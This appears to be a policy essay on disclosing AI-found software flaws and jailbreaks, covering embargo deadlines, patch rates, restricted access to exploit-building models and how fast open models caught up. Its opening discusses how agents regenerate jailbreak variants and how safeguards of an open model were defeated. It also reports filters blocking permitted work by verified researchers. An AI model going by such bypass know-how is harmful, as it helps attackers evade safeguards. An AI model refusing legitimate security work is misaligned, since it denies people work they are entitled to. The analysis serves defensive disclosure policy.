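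Part of this argument applies to jailbreaks, since fixing one prompt protects few people if attackers can easily generate variants. But someone who learns that an agent is easy to hijack can stop giving it access to their email, while a jailbreak's potential victims usually have no similar way to protect themselves. Publishing every working jailbreak would therefore help attackers more than it would help the public.

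The effort needed to produce a new variant of a jailbreak depends on the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research combining simple, public techniques found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. Hiding any one jailbreak for those two models achieves almost nothing. Results from Jailbreak Foundry suggest that newer models may be harder to jailbreak.

Some safeguards have held up better. In a public challenge in early 2025, 339 people had more than 300,000 chats with a model behind Anthropic's filters. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, four teams passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a nearly universal one. That is about one successful team for every 75,000 chats. The filters made rediscovery hard work for people, but agents can make that many attempts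 without tiring. The challenge also took place before today's agents existed.

When agents can easily generate variants of an attack, the most useful report describes the class of weakness, with enough examples for the developer to reproduce it. The developer can then have an agent generate new variants and hold some back from the repair work to test the fix. Suppose 120 of 200 test variants work on the day of the report. A week later, the original prompt fails, but 90 of the 200 still work. Someone who tested only the original prompt would record a fix in seven days, even though the developer had stopped only a quarter of the working variants.

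The time until nearly all the test variants fail is a better measure, and the developer could publish it without publishing any prompts. It should also publish how many harmless requests the new filter blocks, since a model that refuses everything would pass the test immediately. Nobody seems to publish such figures yet, so it is hard to tell whether a developer has closed a whole class of weakness or only blocked the examples it received. The clearing house's proposed statistics on repair times would not show the difference either, unless the clearing house also tested variants.

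### Answers that are dangerous in themselves

The ease of regenerating a jailbreak does not justify publishing what the jailbroken model wrote. An attacker needs access to a vulnerable model and either some skill or a capable agent to regenerate a jailbreak, but someone who finds weapon instructions online needs none of these. If a researcher posts the instructions to prove that a jailbreak works, copies will remain even if the developer blocks the jailbreak the next day.

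The finder can usually prove that a jailbreak works without publishing the model's harmful answers. A specialist can privately confirm that an answer would give real help, and the finder can then publish the type of harm, the models affected, and the dates of the report and the fix. A zero-knowledge proof couldn't replace the specialist, because no program can reliably check whether instructions for a weapon would work.

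Some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are illegal even to possess, so a researcher could commit a crime by attaching them to a report as evidence. Only one of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues compared gave any guidance on this. FLARE-AI provides such guidance.

The full prompt deserves similar care when it unlocks help with weapons. Even after the first developer fixes the weakness, the prompt may still work on another capable model, and publishing it could then help someone who couldn't have found a jailbreak alone. An open-weight model may stay vulnerable for as long as people keep copies, so a fixed embargo is a poor guide to when such a prompt is safe to publish.

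## Shorter and automatic disclosure deadlines

A fixed embargo works better for ordinary software flaws than for jailbreaks, because a vendor can usually fix a software flaw permanently. In November 2026, two organizations that report many such flaws, Google's Project Zero and Anthropic, shortened their embargoes because of AI. Project Zero also decided to publish on a fixed date whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw.

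### One flaw under the old and new rules

Under the policy Silvanovich announced on 13 November, Project Zero publishes each flaw 90 days after reporting it. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. The team no longer gives 14 extra days to a vendor whose patch is nearly ready. The only standing exceptions are for flaws that attackers are already using, flaws that others have made public, and vendors that ask for publication.

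Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) set shorter but more flexible limits. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic gives the vendor 30 days if the severity is high or critical and 45 days otherwise, instead of 90 for all. Anthropic waits 30 days after a patch is out before publishing full technical details, down from 45. If a maintainer doesn't answer, Anthropic turns to an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30.

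Suppose each organization reports a high-severity flaw on 1 March 2027. The table shows when the details would come out, assuming that Anthropic, like Project Zero, publishes them at the deadline if there is no patch.

| Policy | Patch on 26 March (day 25) | Patch on 15 May (day 75) |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, old | 25 April | 14 June |
| Project Zero, new | 30 April | 30 April, 15 days before the patch |
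| Anthropic, old | 10 May | 29 June |
| Anthropic, new | 25 April | 31 March, 45 days before the patch |

If the flaw were less severe, Anthropic would give the slow vendor until 15 April. If Project Zero reported the flaw a year later, it would publish on 31 March 2028 in both cases.

Project Zero's new rule is slightly more lenient than the old one for vendors that patch quickly. The team used to publish details 30 days after a patch, but now it waits until the full disclosure period ends. With a 90-day period, any flaw fixed in under 60 days stays secret longer than before. In 2021 vendors took an average of 52 days to fix Project Zero's flaws, according to PortSwigger. At that speed, the team would publish on day 82 under the old rule and day 90 under the current one, so the rule only becomes stricter in February. Vendors also have a new reason to hurry, because patching a day sooner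 gives users another day to install the fix before the details come out.

### Why shorten the embargo

Both organizations argue that someone else is now more likely to find a flaw during the embargo. Neither gives a rate of rediscovery, though the benefit of a shorter embargo depends heavily on it. If other people rediscover 5.7% of flaws a year, as RAND estimates, cutting the embargo from 90 days to 30 lowers the chance of rediscovery from 1.4% to 0.5%. If they find half of all flaws within 30 days, the same cut lowers the chance from 88% to 50%.

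Project Zero justifies ending the 30-day wait after a patch by arguing that attackers can now build an exploit from the patch almost immediately. Silvanovich calls this a reasonable but imperfect assumption, and thinks the wait misled users into believing the flaw was still secret.

The remaining reason is the number of reports. Project Zero finds several flaws a week in programs where it used to find a few a year. The team often had to write to a vendor several times before both sides agreed on whether a flaw was fixed, and it no longer has time for this. A disclosure date that depends only on the day of the report needs no negotiation, and software can track it. The team will still record whether a fix works, but the result won't change the date.

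Anthropic's record is a good argument for automatic deadlines, because vendors have little reason to respect a deadline that the finder lets slip. Anthropic's policy already had a 90-day limit, yet the company is holding unpublished reports of high- and critical-severity flaws past that limit and is now giving their maintainers another 30 days.

The drawback is that Project Zero may publish a flaw days before the patch. PortSwigger reports that vendors needed the 14-day extension for 14% of flaws in 2021. Under a strict 90-day rule, those flaws would have become public before they were fixed, unless the vendors had worked faster.

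### Should severe flaws have shorter deadlines?

Project Zero ignores severity when it sets deadlines, because severity affects how much harm an attack does but not how likely attackers are to find the flaw. The illustrative model supports this policy, since a more severe flaw does more harm both when attackers hold it in secret and when everyone can read about it. If severity doubles both harms, the best day to publish stays the same.

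But severity does affect what attackers do with a flaw after finding it. Someone with ten flaws will probably build an exploit for the one that gives full control of the machine. Severity also affects which flaw a vendor should fix first, and Anthropic's rule makes most sense as a way to set that order. However, a shorter deadline helps only if the vendor can meet it. If the vendor needs 60 days for every fix, Anthropic's rule exposes users longest to the most dangerous flaws.

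Vendors can also dispute severity ratings. Open Source Security's *Vulnerability economics* (2026) says that a low rating makes it easier for a company to delay a fix, and that researchers who want payment tend to accept the company's rating. Under Anthropic's rule, a vendor gains only 15 days by getting a flaw's rating lowered from high to medium, but a dispute over each of several hundred reports would bring back the negotiation that Project Zero wants to avoid. Project Zero can ignore severity more easily than most because it reports only flaws it considers substantial.

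### Does it help to wait after a patch?

Anthropic still waits 30 days after a patch before publishing a write-up, and its experiments partly support this delay. Claude Mythos Preview built exploits from only eight of 18 Firefox patches, so a write-up could have helped an attacker with the other ten. The delay protects less against an attacker who would accept any way into the browser, since GLM-5.3 built a working attack on all six Firefox versions from public fixes.

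Thirty days is also too short for many users. In research that Lbath and colleagues cite, silent updates took 27 days to patch half of 8.4 million vulnerable computers, and manual updates took 41. In large companies, a patch can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines. A longer wait would protect more machines, but it would keep defenders from using the details to write detection rules.

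Deciding patch by patch whether to wait seems best while models can build exploits from some patches and not others. Anthropic could run its best public model on each patch the day it comes out. If the model builds an exploit, the write-up gives attackers little help, and Anthropic could publish at once. If the model fails, the 30-day wait is probably worth keeping.

### How many reports get fixed

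Short deadlines work only if someone has time to make the fixes. Lbath and colleagues compared several programmes, some of which predate AI, by the share of reports that maintainers had fixed.

| Programme | How reports arrive | Reports | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, Google's AI system | Selected individually | 87 | 94% |
| Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | Selected individually | 376 | 93% |
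| FuzzingBrain, an AI system | Selected individually | 62 | 58% |
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | Through the project's own workflow | 23,907 | 71% |
| syzbot, which tests the Linux kernel, within 90 days | In bulk | 8,387 | 26% |
| Anthropic, reviewed by an outside firm | In bulk | 1,871 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet, run by OpenAI | In bulk | 2,118 | 24% |
| XBOW, on the HackerOne platform | In bulk | 1,060 | 12% |
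| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 5% |

These figures don't prove that sending reports in bulk causes the low shares. The programmes covered different software and found flaws of different severity, and maintainers have had little time to fix the newest reports. But syzbot's 26% comes from 2019 to 2023, so bulk reports were overwhelming maintainers before AI started writing them.

If maintainers fixed only 25% of Anthropic's reviewed reports by the deadline, Anthropic would publish three unfixed flaws for every fixed one. Its policy reduces this danger by exempting flaws that AI found and no person has reviewed.

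The time to fix a flaw has hardly changed either. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers, gives vendors 120 days to fix them. In a sample of 1,417 of its advisories, the median fix took between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. At that pace, most of these flaws would still be unfixed after 60 days.

Vendors may be working to the deadline they are given. The medians are just below 120 days, and vendors facing Project Zero's 90-day limit averaged 52 days in 2021. But the two programmes report different flaws, and vendors averaged 80 days under the same Project Zero limit in 2019, so the deadline can't be the only factor.

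Chrome has far more staff than most projects, so its fix times help show what is possible. In 2026 it fixed flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 36 to 45 days. More than half of those fixes would miss the 30-day limit that Google's own researchers will impose in 2028. The median was 16 to 26 days for reports that name an AI system as the finder, perhaps because those reports are easier to act on or the flaws are simpler.

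### What vendors and volunteers object to

Vendors warned Project Zero that a very short deadline could make them fix the flaws it reports before worse ones from other sources. They also said that a vendor that can't meet a deadline may stop trying. In response, Project Zero is shortening the deadline in stages, which gives vendors until 2028 to improve.

That is a reasonable answer to the danger of giving up, but it only postpones the problem of priorities. A flaw found by the vendor's own staff has no publication date, so the vendor will tend to prioritize flaws that have one. Vendors could reduce this risk by setting the same deadline for their own findings.

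Some repairs take more than 30 days however hard people work. The PHP flaws took 71 days from the first report to the patch, partly because the possible fixes risked breaking other software. A 60-day rule would have put the details online on 10 October, 11 days before the patch, and a 30-day rule on 10 September. Anthropic will negotiate a timetable for critical infrastructure and for flaws in a shared technical standard. Project Zero allows only rare exceptions, as it did for the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre, and urges vendors to plan other ways to protect users, because attackers may find the flaw first anyway. This is sound advice, but a plan made in advance won't help a power company that can't switch off its equipment, so Anthropic's broader exception is better in such cases.

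Volunteer maintainers are the least able to work faster. Nick Craig-Wood's rclone project received about 20 private reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026, as quoted by Willison (2026). That is about 240 times the earlier rate. About three quarters of the reports contained something that needed attention.

Anthropic tries to lighten this load by including a patch or workaround with its reports where it can, and by agreeing on a pace with a project before sending it many reports. This probably helps more than the deadline does. A volunteer with 40 reports waiting can review a good patch in less time than it takes to write one, whereas a deadline doesn't help them work faster.

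### Handling flaws in public

On 26 October the curl project stopped keeping most flaws secret. Researchers now report low- and medium-severity flaws in curl's public issue tracker, and only high and critical flaws stay private. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, describes the process in *Scrutinize our assessments*, on daniel.haxx.se. Anyone can comment on whether a report describes a real vulnerability and how serious it is. The developers merge a fix as soon as it works and publish the formal advisory with the next release. In recent years, they could quickly rate more than 90% of submissions below high severity.

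Exhaustion prompted the change. Stenberg doesn't expect it to reduce the work per report, but he hopes more people will share that work. Whenever curl announced a batch of fixes, researchers with AI tools searched the fixes for gaps and similar mistakes. Now they can do so before the release.

The drawback is that attackers can read about a flaw while users are still waiting for the fix. Curl normally puts out a release every eight weeks, so a fix that developers merge just after a release could be public for nearly two months before most users get it. Stenberg accepts this because the flaws are minor. But a severity rating covers a single flaw, and attackers combine flaws, as GLM-5.3 did when it used two against Firefox.

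Curl and Anthropic both use severity to set the length of an embargo, but in opposite directions. Anthropic gives a milder flaw a longer embargo because fixing it is less urgent, while curl gives it none because disclosing it does less harm. Curl's choice fits a project that is short of time, since keeping a flaw secret takes work.

*Dear Open Source Developers* (Bressers, 2026) describes the work that keeping a flaw secret creates for developers. They can't use their public code repository or its automatic tests, can't ask the community to review the fix, and have to remember who knows about which flaw. Bressers expects companies to demand immediate fixes for public flaws so they can pass audits, and encourages volunteers to refuse.

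Bressers concedes that publicity might help attackers, but thinks it matters more whether it helps developers. This is a fair defence of volunteers, who promise their users nothing, but it doesn't show that users end up safer. Bressers calls the expected benefits speculation.

### Reports as ordinary bugs

Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead security for the Go programming language, goes further in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) and questions why maintainers should give security reports priority. Researchers used to offer rare knowledge and keep quiet about it, and maintainers owed them a prompt answer and public credit in return. Now maintainers and attackers can both run a model that finds the same flaws, so the researcher's knowledge and silence are worth less. The hard part is deciding which findings matter, and a stranger's report takes about as much work to check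 as a model's output.

This is convincing for flaws that any model finds, but not for all flaws. Project Zero's *Fuzzers vs. AI* compared Google's AI system with a traditional automated tester on Chrome's JavaScript engine, and a substantial share of the flaws could be found by only one of them. A maintainer can still learn something new from a report by someone with an unusual method.

Frederik Braun made a similar objection, and Valsorda agreed that maintainers need a way to pick out the most severe reports and those from trusted people. Maintainers would still have to look at every report to do this, which takes time that a small project may not have. Larger projects can automate this work. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes a system that discards duplicates, tests whether each flaw is real and finds the right developer. A person used to spend five to 30 minutes or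 more on each report, and Google estimates that the system saves hundreds of hours a month.

Avery Pennarun replied that the flood may be temporary, because once developers catch most flaws before release, the remaining ones will be hard to find and reports will be valuable again. Valsorda thinks the present situation will last at least as long as models keep improving. If Pennarun is right, projects should avoid doing anything hard to reverse, such as driving away their best researchers.

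### The defence of coordination

Writing for Red Hat, Fox (2026) argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, whose title uses a nickname for the flood of AI-found flaws, that the speed of AI can't replace a process built on human trust. MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026), apparently a Spanish version of the same article, says that after a model finds a flaw, specialists still have to confirm it, judge its real effect, write a reliable fix and advise the people who run the software. Red Hat has a commercial interest in this view, since customers pay it for much of that work.

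Most of these tasks need coordination but not secrecy, and curl now does them in public. Secrecy is most useful just before a release, when many companies have to act at the same time. Space Rogue (2026) gives an example in *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit*. The security company Semgrep heard about a serious flaw less than a day before the planned announcement and used that time to add detection rules and prepare messages to customers. Another company then published about six hours early, before the vendor had released the patch.

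Longer embargoes with many members are harder to justify. *PHP2Shell* (Moussouris, 2026) describes a leak from the PHP embargo. After one researcher mentioned a bug was coming, staff at the software company Chainguard used a frontier model to find the same flaws that night, according to the company's chief executive, Dan Lorenc. Chainguard later shipped the patch more than six hours before the agreed time because Lorenc believed attacks had begun. The PHP Foundation disagreed with that decision and had found no working public exploit.

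Lorenc's rule is to respect an embargo unless there is evidence of attacks. Under this rule, each embargo member would judge the evidence alone, and one mistaken member could expose everyone else's users. The members could instead agree beforehand on what counts as evidence and who decides.

### Faster releases and temporary shut-offs

A disclosure deadline doesn't address the period when a fix is public but not yet released. Developers of the OCaml web library cohttp received a report on 11 August, shared a fix on 14 August and released it on 20 August, according to OSV's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026). Nine days would satisfy any of the new policies, but the fix was public for six days before the release, and Anil Madhavapeddy's website received suspicious requests within about ten minutes. Madhavapeddy wants open-source projects to patch and release faster, according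 to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026).

Chrome is moving towards near-continuous releases. In July it was switching to a new major version every two weeks, with weekly security updates, and testing two security updates a week. Google says it takes one to two days to assess a bug and write, test and release the fix, which must describe the fastest cases, given the median of 36 to 45 days for outside reports. Users then have to restart the browser, which they often put off, so Google is working on replacing parts of Chrome while it runs. On Macs, Chrome already restarts itself to install an update when it has no windows open.

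Few projects could copy this. Frequent releases need automatic tests good enough to catch a bad patch, and users who accept updates without checking them, which hospitals and banks may not do.

Switching off the affected feature can protect such users until they are ready. Hackaday's *After stumbling from CVE to CVE will Linux get a kill switch* (2026) describes a "kill switch" for the Linux kernel proposed by Sasha Levin, an engineer at NVIDIA. When a program calls the vulnerable function, the kernel returns a preset answer instead of running the function. The rest of the system can in theory keep running, though programs that rely on the function may fail. Project Zero has also described emergency systems that large vendors use to fix a few urgent flaws much faster than through their normal updates.

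Other defences can block an attack even if nobody knows about the flaw. In CX Today's *Anthropic Exposes the Enterprise Patch Gap as Exploitation Hits “Minus Seven Days”*, Vincent Danen of Red Hat argues that these defences matter more than the patch if attacks begin before it. He says they also let a company install the patch later without much worry.

Measures like these make early publication safer, because users can protect themselves before a patch exists. But an instruction to switch off a particular function also gives attackers a hint about where the flaw is. If an agent can find the flaw from that hint within hours, administrators who switch the function off by hand will often be too late, so vendors would need to distribute the change automatically, as they do with patches.

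## Restricting access to models that can generate attacks

A disclosure deadline controls when attackers can read about a flaw. But if an attacker's agent can find the flaw unaided or build an exploit from the patch, the attacker needs a capable model more than a write-up. Some AI developers therefore restrict access to the model. They give it to selected defenders first, train it to refuse requests that could help an attacker, and relax these safeguards for security workers who prove their identity.

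Restricting access to a model that can generate attacks protects people only while attackers can't get an equally good model elsewhere. When Anthropic first restricted access on a large scale, in April 2026, attackers could get one elsewhere in less than five months.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and did not plan to release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. One flaw in OpenBSD was 27 years old. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models soon and wanted defenders to find and fix as many flaws as possible before then.

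Twelve launch partners, including Anthropic, received the model to search their own software and open-source code. They included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and many had been using it for several weeks before the announcement. More than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

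On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes checking and fixing them as the new bottleneck. The company also predicted that many rivals would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards.

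### Identity checks and refusals

OpenAI had started checking users' identities in February, under the programme described in its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), and it added higher tiers in April. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), people who pass the strictest checks can use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work. In an example OpenAI published for the later GPT-5.5, the ordinary version refuses to write an exploit for a known flaw and offers to help detect the flaw instead, while the version for verified users writes a demonstration exploit.

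Anthropic reorganised its programme into three tiers on 6 October, and Glasswing members are moving to the highest. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
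| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None |

An individual applicant needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. For the upper two tiers, an organization must run background checks, use logins that resist phishing, and show that it does this kind of work. The US government helps review applications for Specialized Access.

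An identity check shows who is asking but not whether they have permission to attack a particular system. A verified tester could lie about having permission, and a thief could take over a verified account. Anthropic therefore generally keeps records of what members do with the models to look for misuse.

Another way to limit misuse is to give people the model's results without the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos in the background and return only a patch or an alert. Enterprise customers can also have Mythos scan code they own for flaws. They can't ask it for an exploit, but an attacker could upload a copy of an open-source program, give the resulting list of flaws to a different model, and ask that model for the exploit. Restricting the output therefore reduces the need to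 vet customers but doesn't remove it.

### How long should defenders have the model to themselves?

Landolt and colleagues use their model of the race between attacker and vendor to answer this question. An AI developer moves first and can release a new AI model to both sides at once, withhold it from both, or give it to the defender some weeks before the attacker. The developer wants to reduce harm from attacks but loses something for every week it delays public release.

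By the paper's estimates, a vendor with Claude Mythos Preview needs about 10 weeks to find a flaw and ship a patch, including 7 for the patch itself. An attacker with the same model needs about 7 weeks to produce an exploit, while one with only the older Claude Opus 4.6 needs about 12. Early access therefore turns the vendor's three-week deficit into a lead of a week or two, which is still too short for most users to install the patch before the exploit is ready.

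When the attacker and defender have the same model, attacks become about a quarter more frequent as that model improves from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, but the total harm barely changes. Giving the defender a head start makes attacks about a fifth less frequent than releasing the model to both sides at the same time. The best head start for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks if there are two flaws to fix and 12 weeks if there is one.

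The case for some head start is stronger than the case for 24 weeks. When Landolt and colleagues varied the estimated abilities at random, early access was still the best choice for this release in 95% of trials. But the best length depends on the penalty for delay, which they had to choose because no public data exist. They also assume that each side can see the other's progress, which makes the defender unrealistically strong, and that the attacker cares only about doing damage and not about its own costs, which makes attacks too frequent. Finally, they assume that the contest ends after 48 weeks.

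The most important omission is competition between developers. In the model, the attacker gets the new abilities only when this one developer releases them. A 24-week restriction starting at the announcement would have lasted until 22 September, but by early September anyone could download an AI model that built exploits about as often as Mythos Preview.

### What happened at the firms with early access

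Mosk provides the best evidence so far on whether a head start works. The study compares 13 firms that had early access (the launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude from all its models. It covers the six months before the April launch and the six months from April to September.

The method, called difference-in-differences, compares how fast the number of published flaws grew in each group. Suppose the firms with access went from 20 published flaws a month to 44, and the others from 10 to 11. The number grew 2.2-fold in the first group and 1.1-fold in the second, so the estimate would be that access doubled it. This is correct only if the number would have grown at the same rate in both groups without Glasswing.

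Mosk estimates that access raised the number of flaws the firms published by about 120%, or 36 more per firm each month. Adding Russian firms to the comparison group did not change the estimate, but those firms published only ten flaws in the whole period. The number of flaws that could do serious damage rose by about 150%, and the extra flaws included types other than the memory errors that AI finds most easily. Flaws credited to the firms' own security teams rose from about 4 to 32 per firm each month, which suggests that the model was producing new discoveries. Vendors fixed flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative as quickly as before.

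The share of flaws exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, but the number exploited did not change. If attackers exploit 7 of 350 flaws before the launch and 7 of 1,050 afterwards, the share falls by two thirds even though no attacks were prevented. Mosk attributes the fall to this kind of dilution and calls it suggestive. The counts are also so small that the study could have missed a moderate rise or fall in attacks.

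So the firms found many flaws that attackers were not yet using. This does not show that they stopped attacks, though they may have prevented some later ones. Before the launch, attackers had probably developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September, so any benefit would take longer to appear.

The launch also changed where outside researchers looked. Many earn bounties for reporting flaws, and they now had to compete with the vendors' own use of Mythos Preview. Researchers who had previously worked only on the 13 firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there, relative to researchers with no such history, and about two and a half times as many in code from other non-Chinese vendors. They did not become less active, so some of the benefit probably reached firms without access. But the decline in reports on the 13 firms' code is only about one flaw every two years for a typical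 researcher in this group, and part of it may continue a trend from 2025.

### Weak points in the comparison

Anthropic picked some of the world's largest software makers, which might have searched their code harder in 2026 anyway. Mosk found no sign that the two groups were diverging before the partners started using the model, and no effect when testing a pretend launch date a year earlier. These checks make it less likely that a gradual divergence explains the result, but they can't rule out something else that happened to the largest US firms that spring.

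A comparison with 26 large non-Chinese firms gives a much smaller and less certain estimate, an increase of about 40%. The comparison has to end in May because some of those firms may have joined Glasswing in June. Publications rose most after May, so the shorter period probably explains part of the gap between the estimates. The true effect of access could still be well below 120%.

China also has different disclosure rules. Since 2021, vendors have had to report flaws to a ministry within two days, and researchers may not publish details before a fix. A constant difference in rules does not bias the result, because the method compares changes. If China had enforced these rules more strictly from April 2026, access would have looked more effective than it was, but Mosk found that Chinese firms published more of their own flaws after the launch.

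The speed of detection affects the exploitation result more than the rules do. The first public evidence of an attack came a median of 175 days after publication for exploited flaws in Chinese products, but on the day of publication for those at the firms with access. In the 12-month comparison, Mosk could count only eight Chinese flaws that attackers exploited within three months, against 59 at the firms with access, so a few more Chinese cases would noticeably change the estimate. When the comparison is with the large non-Chinese firms, where detection is about as fast, the share exploited within one month did not fall significantly, but the share exploited within three months fell by about two thirds.

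Mosk also can't see whether users installed the fixes, or how many flaws the firms found but haven't published. The 13 firms together published about 470 extra flaws a month. At that rate, it would take nearly two years to publish the 10,000 serious flaws that Glasswing partners found in the first weeks. The two figures cover different groups of organizations, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests a longer head start would be of limited use without more people to write and check fixes.

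### How quickly open models caught up

In mid-August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that later built working attacks on six Firefox releases. Scores on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model gets in building exploits, show how quickly the gap closed. Mosk gives four of the scores, and eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives those for GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5.

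| Model | Released in 2026 | Who could use it at release | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | Selected organizations | 57.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | Anyone, with safeguards | 40.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | Anyone, with safeguards | 38.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | Selected organizations | 78.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | June | Anyone, open weights | 21.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | August | Anyone, open weights after two weeks | 54.4 |

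Anthropic's own test gave a similar result. GLM-5.3 built an exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%) (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?*). A difference of six successful attempts could easily be due to chance.

By this measure the open model was four months behind, or nearly five if we count to the date people could download it. On Epoch AI's broader index of cyber tests, Barry puts the lag at six to seven months. Mosk cites a UK AI Security Institute estimate of four to seven months for the best Chinese models before GLM-5.3. The broader figures better reflect overall ability, but an attacker who wants exploits needs only the ability to produce them, which spread fastest.

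Defenders kept part of their advantage in August, because those with Mythos 5 still had a considerably better model. They may keep a lead of several months for as long as new restricted models keep appearing. But each lead protects only against attacks that the newest model can generate and open models can't. By September, anyone's agent could probably find the flaws that Mythos Preview could find in April, whether or not vendors had fixed them.

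Z.ai tried a short version of the same approach. It gave GLM-5.3 to selected partners first and held back the weights for two weeks. An expert quoted by Baptista and Chen said this may have been the first time a Chinese developer publicly delayed an open release for safety. Two weeks was enough to report flaws but seldom enough to fix them. Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users, but such a limit is hard to enforce once the weights are public. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, had warned when discussing GLM-5.2 that people who run an open model themselves can get around its safeguards. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards.

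By 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Blanco reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert considers this a reason not to ban open models. The lack of attributed attacks is weak evidence that the model is harmless, because investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used.

### Unequal protection

Restricted access leaves some people's software less secure because of where its maker is based. Mosk compares Anthropic's terms to an export control set by a private company. The harm can also spread beyond the excluded countries. Most of the exploited flaws in Chinese products are in routers and cameras, which attackers infect and combine into large networks that they can use against anyone.

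Several things partly offset this inequality. Chinese users of Windows or Chrome benefit when Microsoft or Google fixes a flaw, and everyone benefits from repairs to open-source code. Outside researchers also seem to have reported more flaws in Chinese products after the launch, though that estimate is based on few people. The excluded firms can now use GLM-5.3, a comparable tool, but its release also ended much of the defenders' head start. A developer therefore can't lengthen the head start without also prolonging the inequality.

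### Private power over who may defend

AI companies now decide which security firms can use the best tools. Organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). A security company without access may lose customers to a competitor that has it. Axios also notes that selective access lets developers make money from models they consider too dangerous to sell openly. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies.

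Releasing the model to everyone would remove this power, but it would also arm attackers. It would be better to let someone else choose who gets access. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually run such projects. So far the main outside check is the US government's role in reviewing the highest tier. That does little to reassure a foreign electric utility, especially after the government's restrictions in June led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 for everyone.

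### Honest researchers refused

Refusals most affect people who follow the rules. When Claude Fable refused Anil Madhavapeddy's request, he switched to another company's model, and an attacker could have done the same. Verification helps some legitimate users quickly. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) describes being blocked by Claude in the morning and approved that afternoon. But independent researchers can apply only for Defense Access, and writing exploits requires the tier above it. Anthropic also admits that its filters still block some permitted work by verified users.

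The usual defence of refusals is that they force attackers to use a worse model. This is a good reason to refuse tasks that only the restricted models can do, but a poor reason to refuse tasks that GLM-5.3 already does reliably. In a six-hour test that eWeek describes, Mythos 5 completed 247 exploit-building tasks and GLM-5.3 completed 130, so refusing the harder ones may stop many attackers. A developer could run the best open model on a sample of the requests it blocks and stop blocking the kinds that model can handle. Some attackers would save a little time, but independent researchers could go back to using the better model for ordinary work.

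## Deciding which parts to release, to whom and when

Once attackers can download a model about as good as the restricted ones, anyone who finds an attack must again decide what to publish. They can decide separately whether, and to whom, to release each part of the finding: the flaw's existence, its severity, the type of weakness, the exploit code, the inputs that work on particular targets, and the fix or detection rule. Restrictions on any part should expire on a set date unless someone gives a new reason to extend them.

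Some organizations already release some parts before others. None seems to go through the whole list, so the procedure below is a proposal.

### What each part is worth

| Part | What it adds for an attacker who has an agent | What it gives defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | A reason to search one product and not another | Time to prepare for an update |
| Measured severity | A reason to continue, or to look for a better flaw | A way to decide which update comes first |
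| Class of weakness | A much shorter search, if there is no patch to read | A chance to switch a feature off or find the same mistake elsewhere |
| Working code | The step at which agents still fail most often | A test for the patch and for detection rules |
| Target-specific inputs | A list of victims, or a prompt that is ready to use | Proof for one owner that their system is vulnerable |
| Fix or detection rule | The location of the flaw, or the pattern it leaves | Protection |

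Target-specific inputs, such as the addresses of vulnerable servers, are the easiest to decide about. A vulnerable server's address is useful to almost nobody except its owner and attackers, so the finder can send each owner only the addresses of their own servers.

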